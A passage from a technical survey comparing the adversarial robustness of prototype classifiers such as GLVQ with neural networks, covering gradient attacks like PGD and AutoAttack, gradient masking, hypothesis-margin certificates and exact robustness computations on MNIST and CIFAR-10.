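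An ℓ0 budget can limit either the number of altered pixels or the number of altered values. A colour pixel has three values, so a budget of 12 pixels can allow changes to 36 values.

The remedy is to treat normalisation as the first step of the classifier. The attacker then perturbs the raw image, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and lets the classifier rescale the result. This is especially important for prototype methods when each pixel is divided by its own standard deviation, s. Measuring Euclidean distance after this division is the same as using matrix LVQ with a fixed Ω that has the values 1/s on its diagonal. A pixel near the edge of an MNIST image is almost always black, so its s may be very small. If s is 0.01, a raw change of 0.3 becomes a change of 30 after rescaling. An attack that applies the limit of 0.3 after rescaling can change that pixel's raw value by only 0.003, so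 it would miss the same weakness that made matrix LVQ easy to attack.

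## Whether an attack is equally strong against both families

An attack with the right norm, budget and units can still miss an adversarial perturbation that exists, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust on a given image. A successful attack does prove that it is vulnerable there, because anyone can inspect the adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the size of the gap depends on the classifier as well as the attack.

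Running the same attack with the same number of steps on two classifiers doesn't make the comparison fair, because the attack may be weaker against one of them. Suppose classifier A has a true robust accuracy of 50% and classifier B has 45%. An attack that is nearly optimal on A might give a measured accuracy of 51%, while the same attack might give 60% on B because B's gradients are misleading. B would then appear nine points more robust than A, although its true robust accuracy is five points lower.

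Errors of this kind occur even between networks with the same architecture. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, attacked two 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and the other with a variant called MART. Under a single strong gradient attack, their accuracies were 42.7% and 50.6%, a lead of 7.9 points for MART. Under the full AutoAttack ensemble, they were 41.3% and 44.9%, a lead of 3.6 points.

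In the 2019 comparison of LVQ models with networks, the same problem probably put the prototype models at a disadvantage. The adversarially trained network's 52% in ℓ2 was too high, as noted, but the larger GLVQ model's 68% is unlikely to be far off. Voráček and Hein later computed an exact value of 69.7% for a GLVQ model of similar clean accuracy.

### From one gradient step to the Carlini–Wagner attack

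The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If the loss is linear around x with gradient g, a perturbation δ raises it by ⟨g, δ⟩. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the largest possible rise is ε‖g‖₁, which FGSM attains. FGSM is therefore the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier. GLVQ with two classes and one prototype per class is such a classifier, because the gradient of d⁺ − d⁻ is 2(w⁻ − w⁺) at every x. In a deep network, the gradient changes between x and the perturbed input, so a single step can end at a point the network still classifies correctly.

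Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects the direction each time:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and take a step of fixed size along it (along its sign, in ℓ∞).
3. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, project it back. In ℓ∞ this means clipping each pixel, in ℓ2 shrinking the perturbation to length ε.
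4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and restart from other random points if compute allows.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) criticise the fixed step size. The loss usually stops rising after a few steps, whatever the step size, and the attack cannot detect this. They conclude that the number of steps is a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

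An attack's strength also depends on its loss. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the softmax value of the correct class, but a low p doesn't guarantee that another class has a higher value. Liu and colleagues give an example with two perturbed versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has 30.3% and the best wrong class 20.2%, so the attack fails, with a cross-entropy of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.7% and a wrong class 57.5%, so the attack succeeds, with a cross-entropy of only 1.057. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours the failed perturbation over the successful one.

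Carlini and Wagner avoided this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) by working with the margin between the scores themselves. Let z_y be the score of the correct class and z_i the highest wrong score. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − z_i, 0)

The second term becomes zero as soon as a wrong class scores as high as the correct one. A small c keeps δ short but may leave the label unchanged, while a large c changes the label but makes δ longer. The attack runs a binary search over c to find the best compromise, which makes it a minimum-norm attack. Other authors often put the margin loss into a fixed-budget attack and still call it C&W, as Liu and colleagues do.

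PGD and fixed-budget C&W each break some images that the other misses. On the first of the two ResNets above, both attacks broke the same 54.7% of the test images, PGD alone broke another 1.8%, and C&W alone broke another 1.6%. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds therefore gives a better estimate of robustness than using only the stronger attack.

### AutoAttack and the defences it broke

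AutoAttack applies this idea to four attacks with fixed settings. Two of them use Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed to set its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, APGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

One version of APGD uses the cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where the logits are the scores before softmax:

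DLR = −(z_y − z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 4 and 1 with the first class correct, DLR is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves both the label and the DLR unchanged, but the softmax value of the correct class becomes 1 to within rounding error, so the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes.

In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradients were zero for almost every pixel. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while APGD with a targeted form of DLR reduced it to 41.2%. The cross-entropy attack also became much more effective when the scores were divided by a positive constant, which does not change the predicted labels.

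Croce and Hein tested the four components on 49 deterministic models. The last column below shows each component's worst case, measured by how many more percentage points of robust accuracy it left than the best of the four on the same model.

| Component | Method | Purpose | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Gradient steps away from the correct class | Cheap standard attack, and the best on randomised defences | 89 |
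| APGD, targeted DLR | Gradient steps towards each of nine wrong classes in turn | Immune to the scale of the scores | under 12 |
| Targeted FAB | Smallest perturbation towards each of nine wrong classes | Approaches the boundary without a fixed budget | 59 |
| Square Attack | Random changes to square patches, up to 5,000 queries | Needs no gradients | 70 |

Each of the four has failed badly on at least one model, though targeted DLR much less so than the others. Over the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the most successful ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Switching to APGD lowered this to 54.0%, and then switching to the untargeted DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%. Changing the loss lowered accuracy several times as much as changing the step size.

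The re-evaluation showed how unreliable published figures were in 2020. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the original paper used 180 restarts of a PGD variant and reported an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. Nine further models with random components all scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

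These corrections changed the ranking of the defences. The highest robust accuracy reported for any of the CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 was 68.7%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 36.5%. Madry and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained network dropped only from 47.0% to 44.0%, which put it ahead. A prototype classifier with a true robust accuracy of 40% would have seemed far less robust than the network reported at 68.7%, even though it was actually more robust.

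### Why distances mislead gradient attacks

The attacks above need a score for each class and a usable gradient. A nearest-neighbour classifier that outputs only a label provides neither. The label is constant inside each stored point's cell, which *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls a Voronoi cell, so the label's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Voráček and Hein fix this by scoring each class by the negative distance from the input to its closest prototype. This keeps the predicted label the same and allows AutoAttack to run. They used this method on prototype classifiers that measure distance in ℓ∞, and compared the accuracy under attack with a proven lower bound. For their own MNIST model, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, accuracy under AutoAttack was 78.9% and the lower bound was 78.7%, so AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For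 a GLVQ model with the same perturbation limit, the gap was 0.3 points, compared with 4.2 in earlier work. The attack explains only part of this improvement, because the lower bound also became tighter.

Even after the repair, a gradient attack pushes the input away from the nearest right-class prototype and towards the nearest wrong-class one, but the nearest decision boundary may be set by a different wrong-class prototype. On a line, for example, suppose an input is at 0, a prototype of its own class is at 1, and two prototypes of one other class are at 2 and −2.2. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring prototypes of different classes, at 1.5 and −0.6. With a budget of 1, the attacker can succeed only by moving left, but the nearest wrong-class prototype is on the right.

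| Quantity that the attack raises | Slope at 0 | End point | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distances, d⁺ − d⁻ | +2 | 1 | No |
| The same difference without squaring | 0 | 0 | No |
| GLVQ's relative distance μ | −0.32 | −1 | Yes |

The first attack moves right and stops at the limit of its budget, where more steps cannot help. The second does not move, because both distances shrink at the same rate. (In more dimensions the two pulls rarely cancel exactly, but they can nearly cancel.) The third moves left, and once it passes −0.1, the other wrong prototype becomes the nearer of the two and pulls it across the boundary.

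μ is not always the better target. Without the prototype at −2.2, the only boundary is at 1.5. With a budget of 2, the first attack reaches it, while the attack that uses μ still moves left and fails.

Random restarts help in this example. If the first attack starts at a random point between −1 and 1, it has a 45% chance of starting left of −0.1 and succeeding, so ten restarts would all fail only about 0.3% of the time. Restarts are much less reliable with hundreds of cells in 784 dimensions. Targeting each wrong class in turn, as AutoAttack does, would not help here because both wrong prototypes belong to the same class, so the attack has to target individual prototypes.

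An attack that uses GLVQ's training loss with an S-shaped f can also fail because the gradient contains the factor f′(μ), which can be very small for well-classified inputs. For f(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−βμ)) and an input with μ = −0.6, this factor is about 0.0001 at β = 20. At β = 200 it is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is zero. Attacking μ directly avoids this problem, and because f is increasing, the same perturbations maximize both μ and f(μ).

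Applying a softmax to distances can cause the same problem. If the squared distances to the nearest right and wrong prototypes are 30 and 60, and the scores are their negatives, the wrong class gets a softmax value of e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks in proportion, and rounding can distort or erase it. A margin loss or DLR on the same scores avoids this problem.

### Searching the neighbouring cells

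An attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier can search through the cells instead of following a gradient. Earlier attacks either smoothed the classifier and attacked the smoothed version, or moved the input in a straight line towards a training point of another class. One of them relied on the claim that the smallest perturbation must lie on such a line. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that this claim is false and that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large.

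Suppose the input is (0, 0), and the training points are (10, 0) from its own class and (10, 1) from another. The boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.5, so a vertical move of 0.5 reaches it. An attack that moves the input straight towards (10, 1) doesn't cross the boundary until (5, 0.5), after a distance of about 5.02, so it overstates the input's robustness by a factor of about ten. With the training points at (100, 0) and (100, 1), the factor would be about a hundred.

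Wang and colleagues instead compute the distance from the input to each wrong-class cell. They go through the wrong-class training points in order of distance from the input, find the point in each one's cell closest to the input, and keep the shortest perturbation found so far. The search can stop at any time with a valid adversarial example, and if it covers every cell, the result is the smallest perturbation that exists.

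Finding the closest point of a cell takes care because a cell has many sides. Moving the input straight to the surface halfway between one wrong point and one right point can leave it closer to another right point. In a sample of such searches on MNIST, the closest point of the cell lay on about 50 of these halfway surfaces, out of roughly 7,600 candidates. An attack that considers the surfaces one at a time would often miss that point.

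The task becomes much harder when the classifier takes a vote among the k nearest points. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) explains that each possible set of k neighbours has its own convex region with a constant label, defined by k(n − k) linear conditions, where n is the number of training points. With the 60,000 MNIST training images and k = 3, there are about 36 trillion sets with 179,991 conditions each. An attack can check only a few of these regions. The attack in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2021), by Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, starts at the input and expands outwards through neighbouring regions until the label changes.

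A nearest prototype classifier is easy to search cell by cell because it uses only one neighbour and has at most a few thousand cells. For such a model, this search is a better test than PGD with any number of steps. A large network cannot be searched this way because it has too many regions to list.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Several routine checks can reveal a weak attack or gradient masking without knowledge of the true robust accuracy.

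The simplest check is to add steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack had not finished. In Liu and colleagues' tests, APGD settled only after about 500 steps in total, although many evaluations use 100 or fewer. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence that the attack was strong enough, because an attack can also settle in the wrong place, like the one that stopped at 1 in the example above.

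If an attack that uses only a model's outputs beats one that also uses its gradients, the gradients are misleading. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was at least 32% under each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based components but 20% under Square Attack, which uses only outputs. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest component, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested. Most comparisons with LVQ use MNIST, where an evaluation that relies on gradients alone probably overstates the network's robustness. The 2019 study reported 93% robust accuracy for Madry and colleagues' network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, while AutoAttack gives 88.5%.

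With a very large budget, robust accuracy has to collapse. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can score higher than the share of the most common class. Liu and colleagues' results on their CIFAR-10 network show how an attack can fail to produce this collapse. At ℓ2 0.5, fixed-budget C&W was stronger than PGD, leaving 62.1% accuracy compared with 63.5%. At ℓ2 3.0, PGD left 0.01%, but C&W left 5.3%, barely lower than at ℓ2 2.0. A robustness curve drawn with this C&W attack alone would overstate the network's robust accuracy at large budgets.

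This check can be stricter for prototype classifiers, because replacing the input with the nearest wrong-class prototype always changes the label, provided the prototype is a valid image. An attack has malfunctioned if the smallest perturbation it finds is larger than the distance to that prototype, or if it finds none within that distance.

Finally, an evaluator can craft adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the classifier being tested. If these transferred examples succeed where the direct attack fails, the direct attack is too weak. A classifier can pass all four checks and still have adversarial examples that no attack has found.

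### Attacks designed for one classifier

When a check fails, the usual response is an adaptive attack, one designed for the specific defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the case for such attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. If a defence contained a step without a useful derivative, they kept the real step in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. AutoAttack also averages the gradient for randomised models, with 20 draws per step.

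Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but not always well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although the original papers had included such tests.

Tailoring the attack to each family seems to conflict with a fair comparison. If experts spend a month on an attack against the prototype classifier but run a standard script on the network, the prototype classifier will probably look worse than it should. Using one fixed attack for both avoids suspicion of favouritism.

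The same attack can be stronger against one model than the other. PGD with cross-entropy works well on a network with moderate scores but may do nothing on a distance-based model whose loss is saturated. A fair comparison needs attacks that come equally close to each model's smallest adversarial perturbation, which may take different methods. An evaluator usually cannot measure this closeness directly, but can bound it using a proven lower limit on the perturbation size, or at least check whether unrelated attacks agree and whether more compute still changes the result. Unequal effort is still a legitimate concern, and the remedy is more work on the neglected model. The evaluator should run every attack that can run on both models against both, add the tailored attacks, and count the worst result for each image.

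### A prototype head with broken gradients

Wang's 2026 preprint, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, shows how difficult this is in practice. Wang takes adversarially trained networks and replaces the final decision with a rule based on distance to prototypes. Each class's prototype combines a running average of the class's embeddings with an average over the images in the batch being classified that the original linear layer assigns to that class.

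This sorting step has no useful derivative, and a tiny change to an image can move it to another class and shift the prototypes abruptly. An early version that used only the batch averages appeared robust, but examples crafted against the linear layer broke it. Wang therefore proposes a mixed-surrogate protocol with three attacks:

1. Attack the linear layer alone and try the resulting examples on the real model.
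2. Attack a smooth copy of the model, in which softmax values replace the hard labels, and transfer those examples too.
3. Run Square Attack on the real model.

Under this protocol, the new head raises robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, both at ℓ∞ 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gain is 1.5 to 2.7 points.

The protocol is much better than plain PGD, but it doesn't test the two models equally. The linear layer is part of the original network, so the first attack on that network is a direct white-box attack. Both gradient attacks on the prototype head are transferred from a substitute, and transferred examples are usually weaker. This alone could produce a difference of two points. A natural addition would be a direct attack on the prototype model that starts from the transferred examples.

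There are other reasons to treat Wang's results with caution. He tests his own defence, and his attack uses 40 steps instead of AutoAttack's 100 and omits FAB. He estimates that these changes to the attack raise all scores by about half a point. He uses 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the set, so the smallest gain on CIFAR-100 amounts to ten images. The prototypes also depend on the batch, so the threat model has to state whether the attacker controls the other images in it.

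### How much stronger attacks have become

Liu and colleagues introduce an attack, sequential difference maximisation (SDM), that targets the flaw in the cross-entropy described above. Its first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage lowers another of the highest probabilities, which leaves more for the most probable wrong class. The cycle can then repeat.

On the ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10, SDM left robust accuracy 4.2 points lower on average than APGD, one component of AutoAttack. Over the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks together, SDM was on average 0.25 points weaker than the full AutoAttack ensemble but used only 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM in the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.4 points on average.

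For adversarially trained networks, a new attack now changes the result by less than a point, whereas AutoAttack in 2020 often changed it by more than ten. The attack combinations in *Adversarial Frontiers* also differed from AutoAttack by only a fraction of a point at the usual ℓ∞ budget. This agreement makes AutoAttack figures for such networks fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't cover prototype classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested only neural networks, and SDM computes its losses from softmax probabilities, so it could run into the same flat gradients as cross-entropy when applied to raw distances.

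## Exact distances, proven bounds and attack results

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's predicted label. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound because an image without a certificate may still be robust. For some classifiers, an evaluator can compute the exact size of the smallest successful perturbation for every image, which gives the true robust accuracy on the test set at every budget.

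If a network keeps 78% accuracy under attack and certificates cover 56% of the test images, its robust accuracy lies between 56% and 78%. A prototype classifier whose robust accuracy is exactly 73% has the higher proven accuracy, but either classifier could be more robust. The order is certain only when one classifier's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, also distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool although nobody can prove it, while a classifier with a simple formula for its distance to the boundary is certifiable even if those distances are tiny.

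### The hypothesis margin as a certificate

The cheapest certificate for a prototype classifier is the hypothesis margin, and its proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let z be a correctly labelled input, a its distance to the nearest prototype w⁺ of the right class, and b its distance to the nearest prototype w⁻ of any other class. (These are plain distances, not the squared ones in GLVQ's loss.) The attacker moves z to a point x at distance r. Then

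d(x, w⁺) ≤ a + r

and, for every wrong-class prototype w,

d(x, w) ≥ d(z, w) − r ≥ b − r

The label cannot change as long as a + r < b − r, which is the same as

r < (b − a)/2

The right-hand side is the hypothesis margin. Once the classifier has found the two nearest prototypes, the certificate costs one subtraction and one halving.

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* proves this for any distance that comes from a seminorm, which is like a norm but can assign length zero to a nonzero vector. Voráček and Hein later showed that the triangle inequality alone is enough, so the inputs don't have to be vectors.

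The proof measures the perturbation with the classifier's own distance, which for matrix LVQ is the length of Ω(x − z). To get an ℓ2 certificate for the pixels, an evaluator has to divide the bound by the largest factor by which Ω stretches a vector. If that factor is large, almost no guarantee remains. Tangent LVQ avoids this problem because every point of its subspaces counts as a prototype and the distance stays Euclidean.

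The certificate works without the true label, so a system can also use it on incoming images. If an image has a hypothesis margin above ε, no image within ε of it has a different predicted label, so it cannot be the result of a successful attack with that budget. Rejecting every image with a smaller margin would catch all such attacks, but it would also reject unaltered images near the boundary.

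The bound can be much smaller than the exact distance to the boundary. If z is at 0 on a line, w⁺ at 1 and w⁻ at 2, the hypothesis margin is 0.5, but the boundary is 1.5 away from z. The proof allows for the worst case, in which z moves directly away from w⁺ and directly towards w⁻. Here, moving z towards w⁻ at first also brings it closer to w⁺.

### The exact distance to one boundary surface

If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, the distance from z to the surface halfway between two prototypes has a simple formula. A perturbation δ reaches this surface or crosses it when

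‖z + δ − w⁺‖² ≥ ‖z + δ − w⁻‖²

Expanding both sides produces the term ‖δ‖² twice, and it cancels. What remains is linear in δ:

2⟨δ, w⁻ − w⁺⟩ ≥ ‖z − w⁻‖² − ‖z − w⁺‖²

By Hölder's inequality, ⟨δ, v⟩ is at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of v, and for any v some δ of each size attains this maximum. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. The smallest successful perturbation therefore has size

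r = (‖z − w⁻‖² − ‖z − w⁺‖²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖ in the dual norm)

For z = (0.2, 0), w⁺ = (0, 0) and w⁻ = (1, 1), the squared distances from z to the prototypes are 0.04 and 1.64, so the numerator is 1.6. The prototypes differ by (1, 1), up to sign.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | (√1.64 − 0.2)/2 | 0.54 |
| Exact ℓ2 distance | 1.6/(2 × √2) | 0.57 |
| Exact ℓ∞ distance | 1.6/(2 × 2) | 0.40 |
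| Exact ℓ1 distance | 1.6/(2 × 1) | 0.80 |

The boundary is the line on which the two coordinates add up to 1. The input's coordinates add up to 0.2, so the attacker has to add 0.8 in total. The smallest change in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is to raise each coordinate by 0.4, which leads to (0.6, 0.4). In ℓ1, the attacker can split the 0.8 between the coordinates in any way.

The ℓ2 formula also shows how much the hypothesis margin gives away. With a and b as before, the numerator b² − a² equals (b − a)(b + a), so

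exact ℓ2 distance = hypothesis margin × (a + b)/‖w⁺ − w⁻‖

The factor on the right is at least 1, again by the triangle inequality, and equals 1 only if z lies on the straight line between the two prototypes. In the example it is 1.05. It grows when the input is far from both prototypes relative to the distance between them, which seems to be normal for images. For Voráček and Hein's MNIST classifier, the hypothesis margin averages 0.39 over the test set, while the exact ℓ2 distance averages 1.99.

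### From one pair to thousands of prototypes

That MNIST classifier has 400 prototypes per class. To change an image's label, the attacker must bring it closer to some wrong-class prototype than to all 400 prototypes of its own class. Each wrong-class prototype therefore gives 400 linear conditions on the perturbed image, and the limits on pixel values, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, are also linear. Finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that meets these conditions is a quadratic program, since the function to minimise is quadratic. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it is a linear program. Standard solvers handle both reliably. The smallest perturbation across all 3,600 wrong-class prototypes gives the exact distance for that image.

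Solving 3,600 programs for each of nearly 10,000 images would take a very long time, so Voráček and Hein avoid most of them. They keep only one of the 400 conditions, which reduces the program to the formula above. Dropping conditions cannot make the attack harder, so the formula gives a lower bound. If the end point of this easier attack also satisfies the dropped conditions, the bound is exact.

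Suppose z is at (0, 0), its class has prototypes at (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the only wrong-class prototype is at (2, 0). If (0, 0) were the only correct-class prototype, the attacker would have to move z a distance of 1, to (1, 0). But (1, 0) is closer to (1, 0.5) than to (2, 0), so the label stays correct. If (1, 0.5) were the only correct-class prototype, the attacker would have to move z a distance of 1.23, to (1.1, −0.55). That point is also closer to (2, 0) than to (0, 0), so 1.23 is the exact distance from z to the decision boundary.

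On MNIST, the shortcut gives the exact ℓ2 distance for 33% of the correctly labelled images. The others need an average of 1.8 quadratic programs each, because only wrong-class prototypes whose lower bound is below the best solution so far require one. For a GLVQ model on CIFAR-10, the shortcut is enough for 73% of the images. Exact certification takes about half a second per MNIST image. A cruder version of the lower bound takes under two seconds for the whole test set. It certifies 67% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, compared with 73.0% for exact certification.

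The limits on pixel values matter because an unrestricted attack may end outside them. For example, if z is at (1, 0), w⁺ at (0.5, 0.5) and w⁻ at (1, 1), the formula gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.35, but the attack that achieves it raises the first pixel to 1.25. An attacker who must keep every pixel between 0 and 1 can raise only the second pixel, and must raise it by 0.5. On MNIST, where most pixels are already at an end of the range, including the limits raises the average lower bound in ℓ2 from 1.86 to 1.96.

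### Which norms allow an exact answer

These programs are convex only because the quadratic terms cancel when two squared Euclidean distances are compared. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard the exact computation is when the classifier measures distance in one norm and the attacker's perturbation is measured in another.

| Classifier's distance | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
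| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| ℓ2 | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For an NP-hard problem, the computing time of every known exact method grows extremely fast with problem size in the worst case. With ℓ1 distances, computing ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks is NP-hard even for a single pair of prototypes. The attacker has to choose which pixels to change within a limit on the total change, and the proof shows that this choice can encode the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

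With ℓ∞ distances, the problem is easy to solve for one pair of prototypes but hard for all pairs together. An image is far from a prototype in ℓ∞ if at least one pixel differs a lot, so each right-class prototype adds a condition of the form "this pixel or that pixel or another". Meeting many such conditions at once is the satisfiability problem of logic. An evaluator therefore has to use a lower bound and an attack for these classifiers, although the two can give very similar results, as on MNIST, where they differed by 0.2 points.

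A Euclidean prototype classifier is therefore unusual because its exact robust accuracy can be computed in all three norms from one trained model. Neural networks allow exact computation only when they are quite small.

### How networks get their certificates

The certified networks with the best ℓ2 guarantees limit how fast their scores can change with the input. If a two-class network takes its label from the sign of a single score f(x) with Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation of length r changes the score by at most K·r, so the label cannot change while r < |f(x)|/K. With more classes, the correct score must stay ahead of every other score. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·L·r. *LipKernel* (2024) therefore counts an image as certified at radius ε if the correct score leads every other score by more than √2·L·ε.

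The hypothesis margin is a certificate of the same type. The distance to a prototype has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so moving the input by a distance r changes the difference between two such distances by at most 2r.

Computing the true Lipschitz constant of a deep network takes a lot of computation. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid upper bound, but usually a very loose one, because no single perturbation is stretched by the maximum amount in every layer. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, derive a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between each pair of class scores. On their MNIST network, the average constant for a pair drops from 266 to 64, which raises the share of images with a certificate at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58 from barely 1% to 63.4%. Because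 the network is the same in both cases, a low certified accuracy may be due to a weak proof method as much as a weak classifier.

The definition of a reported figure also needs checking. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code is mathematically proven correct, to guard against bugs that could make its certificates worthless. It certified 95.74% of the 10,000 MNIST test images at a budget of 0.3. But this figure counts every image whose predicted label cannot change within that budget, including misclassified images, so it may exceed the certified robust accuracy.

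### MNIST in ℓ2

The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. The last row comes from Fazlyab and colleagues, and the others come from Voráček and Hein.

| Classifier | Proven lower bound | Upper bound | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 73.0 | 73.0 | 97.3 |
| GLVQ | 67.1 | 67.1 | 95.8 |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 47.3 | 47.3 | 96.9 |
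| GloRob (limit on the whole network's Lipschitz constant) | 62.8 | 81.9 | 97.0 |
| OrthConv (length-preserving convolutions) | 61.0 | 75.5 | 98.1 |
| LocLip (Lipschitz constants near each image) | 55.8 | 78.2 | 96.3 |
| BCP | 47.9 | 64.7 | 92.4 |
| CAP | 44.5 | 67.9 | 88.1 |
| Fazlyab and colleagues' network | 63.4 | 88.0 | 96.3 |

In 2020, the hypothesis margin certified only 34.4% for GLVQ at this budget, which made GLVQ look less robust than every network in the table. The exact computation gives 67.1%, which is above every network's proven accuracy. This increase comes entirely from the better calculation and is several times larger than the differences papers usually report between defences.

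Training the prototypes improves robustness further. Voráček and Hein adjust them to raise the lower bound on each training image's distance to the decision boundary, up to a cap. The cap prevents a few very safe images from making up for many vulnerable ones. This training brings robust accuracy to 73.0%, compared with 47.3% for the nearest-neighbour rule.

Voráček and Hein correctly conclude that their classifier has better guarantees than the networks, since its 73.0% exceeds every lower bound in the table. But it is certain to be more robust than only two of them, BCP and CAP, whose upper bounds are 64.7% and 67.9%. GloRob, OrthConv, LocLip and Fazlyab and colleagues' network might each be more robust than the prototypes, because 73.0% lies between their lower and upper bounds.

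The widths of these intervals are not directly comparable. Voráček and Hein attacked OrthConv with AutoAttack, whereas the upper bounds for the other networks come from weaker attacks. AutoAttack might lower GloRob's 81.9% considerably, though perhaps not below 73.0%. OrthConv is also the only network they trained themselves. They tried 20 settings and kept the best result from any epoch, which favours the network. However, they also had to pad the images to fit an architecture designed for CIFAR-10, which they say was probably not the best way to adapt it.

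Networks trained with the same method can have different intervals. Fazlyab and colleagues list a GloRob network at 50.1% to 68.9%, with a clean accuracy of 92.9%. The prototypes are certainly more robust than that network, but they may not be more robust than the GloRob network in the table. The choice of baseline also affects the apparent improvement. Fazlyab and colleagues claim a lead of 7.5 points in certified accuracy on MNIST over LocLip's 55.8%, but the lead over the better GloRob network is 0.6 points.

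### Several norms at once, and ℓ∞ alone

Because a Euclidean prototype classifier has exact distances in all three norms, an evaluator can also compute how often it withstands an attacker who may choose the norm. An image counts as robust in the union only if no perturbation within any of the three budgets changes its label. Voráček and Hein compared their classifier on this measure with MMR-U, a network trained for certificates in several norms.

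| MNIST, in per cent | ℓ1 1.0 | ℓ2 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| GLVQ | 94.2 | 93.2 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| MMR-U | 79.2–93.6 | 89.6–93.8 | 87.6 | 79.2–87.6 |

Voráček and Hein's prototypes are certainly more robust in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and the MMR-U network is certainly more robust in ℓ∞. In the union, the prototypes' 85.8% falls inside MMR-U's interval, so either could be more robust. Voráček and Hein's claim that their classifier does significantly better in the union is true only of the guarantees.

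For the prototypes, the union is little more than an ℓ∞ test. They score the same in both, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks break hardly any image that the ℓ∞ attack leaves intact. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 2.8, nine times the ℓ2 budget. If MMR-U's true ℓ1 accuracy is near the top of its interval, the union will be little more than an ℓ∞ test for that network too, and it would be ahead of the prototypes.

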